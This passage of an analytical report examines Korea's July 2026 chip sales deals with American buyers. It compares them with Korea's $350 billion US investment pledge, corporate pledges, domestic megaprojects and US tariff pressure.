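SK hynix did change one plan because of the market. It stopped reviewing a share listing for Solidigm, its American storage subsidiary, and a pre-listing sale of Solidigm shares to investors. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, cited market volatility and the fall in chip shares (권 and 박). SK hynix had completed its own American listing in July, raising $26.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

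SK hynix can probably do without the Solidigm money. It made 83 trillion won in operating profit in the third quarter and plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. A long fall in share prices would be more dangerous for the companies that buy from its customers, especially AI developers and smaller cloud companies that need outside funding to rent or buy accelerators.

### Can the buyers pay?

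Nvidia can afford its memory at current sales. It reported earning $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 25 and returning $28.1 billion to shareholders. Buying $80 billion of memory a year from SK hynix would cost $20 billion a quarter, which Nvidia could cover in full for a while by suspending dividends and share buybacks.

Memory costs are nevertheless becoming a burden for Nvidia. In August, it forecast a gross margin of 74 percent for that quarter, less than analysts had expected, and warned that memory costs would reduce it (S&P Global, 2026). The actual margin was 74.8 percent. Shilov reports that rising costs have since led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which probably means its customers will pay part of the increase.

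Nvidia told investors in August that the five largest cloud companies would invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Nvidia also said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers' forecasts pointed to its sales doubling in the following year, but that it expected growth of only about 70 percent because it could not get enough supplies.

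Given these numbers, a default is unlikely while the boom lasts, but they are a poor guide to what would happen afterwards. If the cloud companies cut their investment, Nvidia would lose sales while still having to take memory it no longer needed, and the market price of that memory would be falling. Several large customers would then ask SK hynix and Samsung for relief from their contracts at the same time.

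The first such requests may come from companies outside AI. Samsung expects demand for phones and personal computers to weaken somewhat in 2027, 박 and 박 report, and phone companies are among those now seeking LTAs. They have thinner margins than Nvidia and can't easily raise prices, so a phone maker that agreed to a high minimum price in 2026 could be paying more than the market price within a year or two.

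## How the deals relate to Korea's earlier investment pledges

The July deals are separate from three other very large promises Korea made in the year before the summit. In 2025, the government pledged $350 billion to the United States in return for lower tariffs, and Korean companies announced another $150 billion of investments there. In June 2026, Korea announced the megaprojects, which are in Korea. Under the July chip deals, American companies would pay Korean ones, so money would flow in the opposite direction from the two 2025 pledges.

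### The $350 billion pledge

On April 2, 2025, President Donald Trump announced a 25 percent tariff on Korean goods. On July 30, the two governments agreed to lower the rate to 15 percent, and Korea promised a $350 billion investment package in exchange. This was more than all Korean direct investment in the United States from 1980 through 2025, which *한미전략투자공사가 바꾸는 산업·공급망질서* (Samil PwC, 2026) puts at $272 billion.

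The lower tariff took effect on August 7, but the governments didn't settle the terms of the investment until November 14, when Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU). The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) divides the money into $200 billion for investments under the MOU and $150 billion for shipbuilding. It also caps Korea's payments at $20 billion in any calendar year.

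Much of the $150 billion for shipbuilding does not have to come from the state. It includes companies' own investments, loan guarantees and ship financing, as Asia Business Daily (2025) reports, and Korean companies keep all the profits. A guarantee can count toward the total even if the borrower repays the loan, so the guarantor never pays anything.

The $200 billion is a much heavier burden, because Korea has to send actual dollars. An unofficial Korean translation of the MOU sets out the procedure:

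1. A US investment committee, chaired by the commerce secretary, consults Korea about a possible project.
2. The committee recommends the project to the US president if it considers the project "commercially reasonable", meaning that it should earn enough to repay Korea.
3. The president selects the project. All selections must be made by January 19, 2029, the day before Trump's term ends.
4. Korea gets at least 45 business days' notice and then pays in installments as the project reaches its milestones.
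5. The money goes to an investment company that the United States manages, which passes it on to a separate company for each project.
6. The two countries split the project's free cash flow equally until each has received the principal and interest due on Korea's money. After that, the United States takes 90 percent.

At $20 billion a year, the payments would take at least ten years, so Korea would still be paying long after Trump had chosen the last project.

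The equal split makes it harder for Korea to recover its money. Suppose Korea puts $10 billion into a power plant, to be repaid over 20 years at a hypothetical interest rate of 5 percent. In the first year Korea would be due $1 billion, half principal and half interest. The plant would have to distribute $2 billion for Korea to receive that amount, because the United States gets an equal share. If the plant distributed $1.2 billion, Korea would get $600 million, and the $400 million shortfall would carry over to later years. If it distributed $3 billion, Korea would get the $1 billion it was due plus $100 million of the remaining $1 billion.

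Kim Yong-beom, Lee's chief of staff for policy, told the National Assembly in November 2025 that the commercial reasonableness test would keep out projects unlikely to repay Korea (Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom*). But the American committee applies the test, and Korea only gives its opinion. If it becomes clear that Korea will not recover its money within 20 years, the MOU allows the two sides to discuss a different split but does not guarantee one.

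Korea may also refuse to pay for a project, but it would then lose the interest on its money until the United States had collected an extra amount equal to what Korea had withheld. The US president could also put a tariff of any rate on Korean goods.

Those penalties are the main reason to take the pledge seriously, since the MOU is not legally binding. Article 25 says it creates no legal rights or duties, and either country can suspend it by written notice. Korea's pledge to the United States is no firmer on paper than Samsung's to Broadcom, but the United States can punish Korea with tariffs, while Broadcom has no comparable way to punish Samsung.

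### The Korean special act and the tariffs

Korea's National Assembly passed a special act on March 12, 2026, to carry out the MOU, and it came into force on June 18. The act created the Korea-US Strategic Investment Corporation, which will pay out the money. Before the corporation pays for a project, a committee under the industry minister reviews whether the project makes commercial sense, and another under the finance minister decides whether to invest. The act also requires the government to seek the Assembly's consent or report to it in advance.

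The corporation started with 2 trillion won of state capital, about $1.4 billion at July's exchange rate, which is too little for payments of up to $20 billion a year. According to Samil PwC, it can also issue bonds, borrow, and use assets from the government's foreign exchange fund. Kim Yong-beom thought Korea could easily raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year from such reserves.

A loophole in the act weakens his assurance about repayment. Korea can invest in a project that fails the commercial test if national security or supply chain stability makes the investment unavoidable. An American request that came with a tariff threat might well qualify.

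In February 2026, before the Assembly passed the act, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the pledge was meant to reduce. Korea could have treated the ruling as a reason to stop, but the Trump administration began replacing the tariffs under Section 301, a law that allows duties in response to unfair foreign trade practices. In July it settled on a 12.5 percent duty on Korean goods, on the grounds that Korea did too little to keep out products made with forced labor.

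On November 25, the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed adding up to 2.5 percentage points to tariffs on Korean goods over alleged excess factory capacity, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). That would bring the total tariff rate back to the 15 percent agreed in 2025. The rate could rise to 25 percent if talks failed or Korea did not keep its commitments. The final decision will come after a public hearing that starts on January 25, 2027.

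Korea is therefore paying for much the same tariff rate as before, on a new legal basis. The new Section 301 duties may also be harder to overturn in court than the earlier ones, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 정 (2026) in *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*.

### What Korea has paid for so far

The governments announced three projects, all in energy, on September 30, 2026. Korea then made its first payment, $2.4 billion, around the beginning of October.

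| Project | Planned cost | Korean money by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Star, a gas-fired power plant in Texas | $22.3 billion | $2.4 billion paid, $7.6 billion more requested | First power planned for 2029 |
| Project Power, eight nuclear reactors | Up to $120 billion | Up to $10 billion possible by the end of the year | Framework only, no final decisions |
| Project North, a gas pipeline and export terminal in Alaska | $54 billion | None announced | Under review |

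The Texas plant should eventually produce 6,472 megawatts. That power would go to data centers built beside the plant, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Korea and the United States Announce Historic Strategic Investment Projects* (2026). The plant's output would exceed the 5,000 megawatts of data centers the companies planned for Korea in July. Korea could therefore pay for the electricity supply of American AI data centers that use Korean memory.

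In early September the two sides were still arguing about who would own the project and who would pay if costs rose, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms*. The American companies Related and NextEra Energy will run the plant and Korea will supply all the investment, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects*.

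Data center operators will pay a fixed charge for the plant's capacity and cover the cost of fuel. Kim Jung-kwan defended the investment by multiplying "6.5 gigawatts by $70 or $80". If he meant dollars per megawatt-hour, and the plant sold its full output all year, it would take in about $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion a year. At 5 percent interest, Korea would be due about $2.2 billion in the first year of repayment, so the plant would need to distribute nearly $4.5 billion, leaving almost nothing for running costs. The interest would fall as Korea got its principal back, so the plant would need to distribute less in later years, but the plan depends on selling nearly all the capacity from the start.

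The plant has no final sales contract, and the developers expect to complete one in 2027. Washington has asked Korea for another $7.6 billion by December 22, 2026, as Lee Hyo-jin (2026) reports in *Korea to decide by late December on $7.6 bil. US funding request*. If Korea agrees, it will have paid $10 billion, or 45 percent of the plant's cost, before any data center operator has signed. The Korean government was still reviewing the request on December 8, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea reviews US request for 2nd payment for Texas energy project* (2026).

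Korea may get some of this money back through orders placed with Korean companies. Under the MOU, the United States is to prefer Korean suppliers over comparable suppliers from other foreign countries, but not over American ones. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that Korean companies should have a chance to sell turbines to similar projects.

The reactors are much less certain. Kim Jung-kwan described the nuclear agreement as a set of broad terms, with sites, schedules and parliamentary approval still to come, while Trump spoke of the eight reactors as already part of the package. If Korea paid both the full $10 billion for early reactor equipment and the second Texas installment by the end of the year, its 2026 payments would total exactly the $20 billion limit.

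Ko (2026) reports in *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* that Trump has also publicly treated Korea's participation in the Alaska project as settled and threatened to double tariffs if Korea stays out. Korea says it will join only if the project makes commercial sense. Opposition lawmakers in Seoul already accuse the government of committing money under pressure without enough protection against cost overruns.

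### Are semiconductors part of the fund?

Kim Yong-beom told reporters in November 2025 that Korea's $350 billion investment pledge did not include semiconductors. According to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2025), the United States had first demanded a much larger total that included an amount for semiconductors. The two sides could not agree on this, so they left semiconductors out and kept the total at $350 billion.

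Yet Article 19 of the MOU lists semiconductors among the fields for investment, along with ships, energy, medicines, critical minerals and AI. Kim most likely meant that Korea had not set aside money for chips or accepted an extra chip pledge. Nothing in the translated text would stop the president from selecting a chip plant.

The $200 billion may leave little money for other projects, because paying for all three energy projects in full would cost Korea about $196 billion. The government says it will stay within the $200 billion ceiling, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea selects Texas power plant as 1st US investment project*. More money could be left if Korea pays for only part of the Alaska project or if the reactor plan shrinks.

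### The $150 billion from Korean companies

When Lee visited Trump in Washington in August 2025, Korean companies announced their own pledge of $150 billion in direct investment in the United States during Trump's term. The shipbuilding part of the government's pledge is also $150 billion, but the White House lists the two separately. Together, the government and the companies had pledged $500 billion.

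The governments agreed only to use their "best efforts" to facilitate the companies' investments. No country or company appears to be obliged to reach the $150 billion total, and the fact sheet does not break it down by company. Hyundai Motor Group announced one of the largest parts, $26 billion from 2025 through 2028, including the American robot factory. Hyundai had already planned $21 billion of that, so the $150 billion was not all new money.

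In the 2025 fact sheet, the two governments listed Korean Air's $36 billion order for Boeing aircraft separately from these investments. If Lee's office had made the same distinction in July 2026, it would have described the $950 billion as expected sales of Korean chips. Those sales are comparable to the Boeing order, except that Korea is the seller and the US is the buyer.

SK hynix's American plans show how easily a company can drop a large investment. Its subsidiary Solidigm had planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in Marcy, New York. Sales from an SK hynix plant in Dalian, China, were supposed to help pay for them, but SK hynix could not get US licenses to ship more American equipment there. Solidigm then gave up the New York plants, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026).

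It is unclear whether the $150 billion included the New York plants, which would have made up 30 percent of it. American export controls on China took away money that the United States wanted SK hynix to spend in New York.

SK hynix broke ground on its $4 billion packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026 and expects to start mass production there in the second half of 2029.

### The megaprojects and their three sizes

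The megaprojects cover chip plants, AI data centers and physical AI. Korean companies would pay for most of the chip plants, while the data centers also need outside investors and tenants. The state would mainly provide infrastructure and approvals.

Published figures for their size include $576 billion, $880 billion and 4,700 trillion won, which is about $3.2 trillion at July's exchange rate. The largest is more than five times the smallest. Exchange rates could not explain that gap, so the figures must cover different investments or different periods.

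A mix-up of currencies may explain the two smaller figures, $576 billion and $880 billion. At 1,528 won to the dollar, 880 trillion won is $576 billion, so "$880 billion" could be a mislabeled 880 trillion won. A rate near 1,528 in June is plausible because the won was rising later in the year, from about 1,463 to the dollar in late July to about 1,320 in December. But $880 billion could also be a real total that includes the data centers and physical AI, with $576 billion covering a smaller set of projects. By SK Telecom's own July estimate, its first 5 GW would cost about $240 billion, which would account for most of the difference.

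The 4,700 trillion won almost certainly covers a much longer period. It is about 1.7 times Korea's annual output, based on Samil PwC's figures for 2025. SK hynix's four plants at Yongin would cost about 600 trillion won, and SK Telecom's full 15 GW would cost about 1,050 trillion won at 70 trillion per gigawatt. Together these are only about a third of the total. The rest would have to come from Samsung and other companies, and from plans that may stretch over decades.

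The smaller figures for the megaprojects are less misleading to compare with the $950 billion, but the two totals still measure different things. The megaproject total is what companies would spend on plants and data centers, while the $950 billion is mostly what they would receive from customers. Adding them would count some money twice, since SK hynix would pay for new plants partly out of its memory sales.

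### How the July deals would fill the new plants

The July deals are meant to secure customers for the new plants in advance, which is why Kim Yong-beom presented them as foreign backing for the megaprojects.

The deals could bring in enough money to pay for the four Yongin plants, which would cost about $410 billion. If SK's $750 billion were all memory, SK hynix would receive $150 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, it kept about 79 percent of its revenue as operating profit. At that margin, the sales would earn about $119 billion a year before tax, enough to pay for the plants in three and a half years. A year earlier, SK hynix kept only about 46 percent. At that margin, it would need six years, or longer if lower prices also reduced its revenue.

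The timing of the deals fits the pledges less well. The July deals run for about five years, to 2030 or 2031, and SK hynix expects to finish equipping only its first Yongin plant around then. Nearly all the memory for the deals will therefore come from existing plants, M15X, and the first Yongin plant. Revenue from the deals can help pay for the later plants, but the deals will have ended by the time those plants open, so SK hynix will need new customers or contract extensions for most of the capacity it plans to build.

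The signed LTAs are a better reason to build than the July documents, which do not oblige anyone to buy. SK hynix is therefore sensible to approve its Yongin spending in stages.

The July deals do less for the other two megaprojects. SK Telecom can't count on Anthropic to take a gigawatt of data center capacity until a lease is signed. For physical AI, the companies announced mostly research plans, which will lead to little manufacturing.

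### Does any San Francisco money count toward a US pledge?

None of the July deals appears to count toward Korea's earlier $350 billion or $150 billion investment pledges. No official or company seems to have said that they do, and there are good reasons in the pledges' terms why they would not.

To count toward the $200 billion fund, money must come from Korea and go to an American project that the US president has selected. Under the July chip deals, American buyers would pay Korean companies, mainly for chips made in Korea. The planned data centers are also in Korea. Nvidia's $1 billion purchase of Naver shares would not count either, because it is an American investment in Korea.

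The same reasoning applies to the companies' $150 billion, which covers direct investments in the United States. But some spending to carry out the deals could count toward that pledge. If Samsung bought equipment for its plant in Taylor, Texas, to make Broadcom's chips, the cost of the equipment could count, but the value of the chips Broadcom bought would not. The same could apply to SK hynix's Indiana plant, which may package HBM for Nvidia.

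The National Pension Service's agreements with American venture capital firms are the only July documents that might lead to much Korean investment in the United States. But they don't commit the service to any amount, and buying a share of a venture capital fund is usually a financial investment, unlike a company's spending on its own plants and businesses.

The July deals would bring Korea $190 billion a year, more than nine times the most it has to pay into the fund annually. But in the payments known by early December, Korea had sent more to Texas ($2.4 billion) than Nvidia had sent to Naver ($1 billion). This comparison may understate payments under the July deals, because American companies were also buying large amounts of Korean memory, and some of those purchases may count toward the $950 billion.

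### American pressure to make memory in the United States

The US government does not appear to have responded officially to the July deals. It has pressed Samsung and SK hynix to build more plants in the United States both before and after the summit.

In January 2026, Lutnick threatened foreign memory makers with a 100 percent tariff if they did not build in America. Two weeks before the summit, just after Samsung and SK had announced large investments in Korea, the pressure on them to invest in the US increased again (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US*). The July deals did little to satisfy this demand, because most of the additional memory they offered American companies would still come from Korean plants.

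In September, Lutnick described a "targeted" chip tariff that would exempt companies producing in the United States and that others should expect to pay (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*). Lee's office replied that no details were final (The Korea Times, 2026, *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks*). By then the two governments were discussing Korean chip investment in the United States as part of wider talks (Wang, 2026, *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans*). Chips had thus returned to the negotiations less than a year after Kim Yong-beom said Korea had kept them out of the fund.

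On December 4, after a groundbreaking ceremony for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry. He did not say what rate would apply to memory chips, and he has often threatened higher tariffs than he later imposed.

Korea's main protection is a clause in the 2025 fact sheet, in which the United States said it intended to give Korean chips terms "no less favorable" than those in any later agreement covering at least as much chip trade. Korean officials had Taiwan in mind. But the clause is not a firm promise, and the United States decides which agreements qualify.

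Even equal treatment might help Samsung more than SK hynix. In January 2026, the United States agreed that Taiwanese companies building American chip plants could import up to a set amount free of the duty, based on the plants' capacity. Under a similar rule, Samsung could earn an allowance for its plant in Taylor. SK hynix's plant in Indiana will package memory but not make wafers, so it might earn a smaller allowance or none.

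A chip tariff would affect the July deals mainly through price. The importer pays the duty, and while memory is scarce, Samsung and SK hynix have little reason to lower their prices to offset it, so Nvidia and the cloud companies would probably bear most of the cost. Much of the HBM reaches the United States inside finished servers, after other companies have packaged it with processors in Taiwan or elsewhere, so the effect would depend on whether the tariff covered chips inside imported equipment.

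The planned Section 301 duty on excess capacity would probably not apply directly to chips, since the USTR proposed to exempt goods already covered by Section 232, the national security law used for chip, car and steel tariffs. But in the investigation behind the duty, the USTR criticized the expansion that the July deals are supposed to support. It noted that two Korean companies hold more than 70 percent of the DRAM market. It also named a planned chip cluster in the southwestern region of Jeonnam and Gwangju as an example of state-backed capacity, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*. It is unclear whether that cluster is part of the June chip program.

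Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that such projects were "not responding to actual demand". That criticism is weak when applied to memory in 2026, when customers want twice as much HBM as SK hynix can supply and American companies are paying deposits to secure their share. Korea's industry ministry said that companies' own investment decisions and market demand drive the expansion. It could cite the long-term agreements as evidence. It could also cite the July deals, but they are weaker evidence because they don't require anyone to buy.

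Greer's argument could look stronger by 2031. If the boom ended while the Korean plants were still opening, the extra memory would push down prices and make it harder for Micron to pay for its American plants. The USTR may also care more about where the plants are than about total demand. Lee Jong-hwan of Sangmyung University thinks the United States is applying pressure because it wants more chip plants on its own soil. He advises Korea to continue its investments at home while staying flexible about adding production lines in America.

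The July deals could also worsen the trade dispute. Korea's goods trade surplus with the United States grew from $28.5 billion in 2021 to $55.2 billion in 2025, according to 정, and the USTR used this as evidence of excess capacity. SK's $150 billion a year alone would be almost three times the 2025 surplus. Much of it would not count toward the surplus with the United States, because memory that Korea ships to Taiwan for packaging is recorded as an export to Taiwan. Even so, Korean officials who promote the $950 billion at home as an export triumph may find it awkward to discuss in Washington.

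The table compares the July chip deals with the earlier pledges. It lists the two parts of the $350 billion pledge separately because they work very differently.

| Promise | Who pays | Where the money goes | Who decides | What is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco chip deals, $950 billion | Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft and other buyers | SK and Samsung, mainly for chips made in Korea | The companies | No known purchase duty in the July documents; separate LTAs bind some buyers |
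| $350 billion pledge: investment fund, $200 billion | The Korean state | Projects in the United States | The US president selects; Korea decides whether to pay | Not legally binding, but the United States can raise tariffs and withhold interest |
| $350 billion pledge: shipbuilding, $150 billion | Korean companies and lenders, with state support | US shipbuilding, partly through finance for Korean shipbuilders | A US committee approves; companies and lenders invest | Not legally binding, but the United States can raise tariffs |
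| Company pledges of August 2025, $150 billion | Korean companies | Their plants and businesses in the United States | Each company | No known duty to invest; the governments promised "best efforts" to help |
| Megaprojects of June 2026, $576 billion or more | Mostly Korean companies, with outside investors for data centers | Chip plants, data centers and physical AI in Korea | Company boards, with state support | Only the contracts that companies sign for each project |
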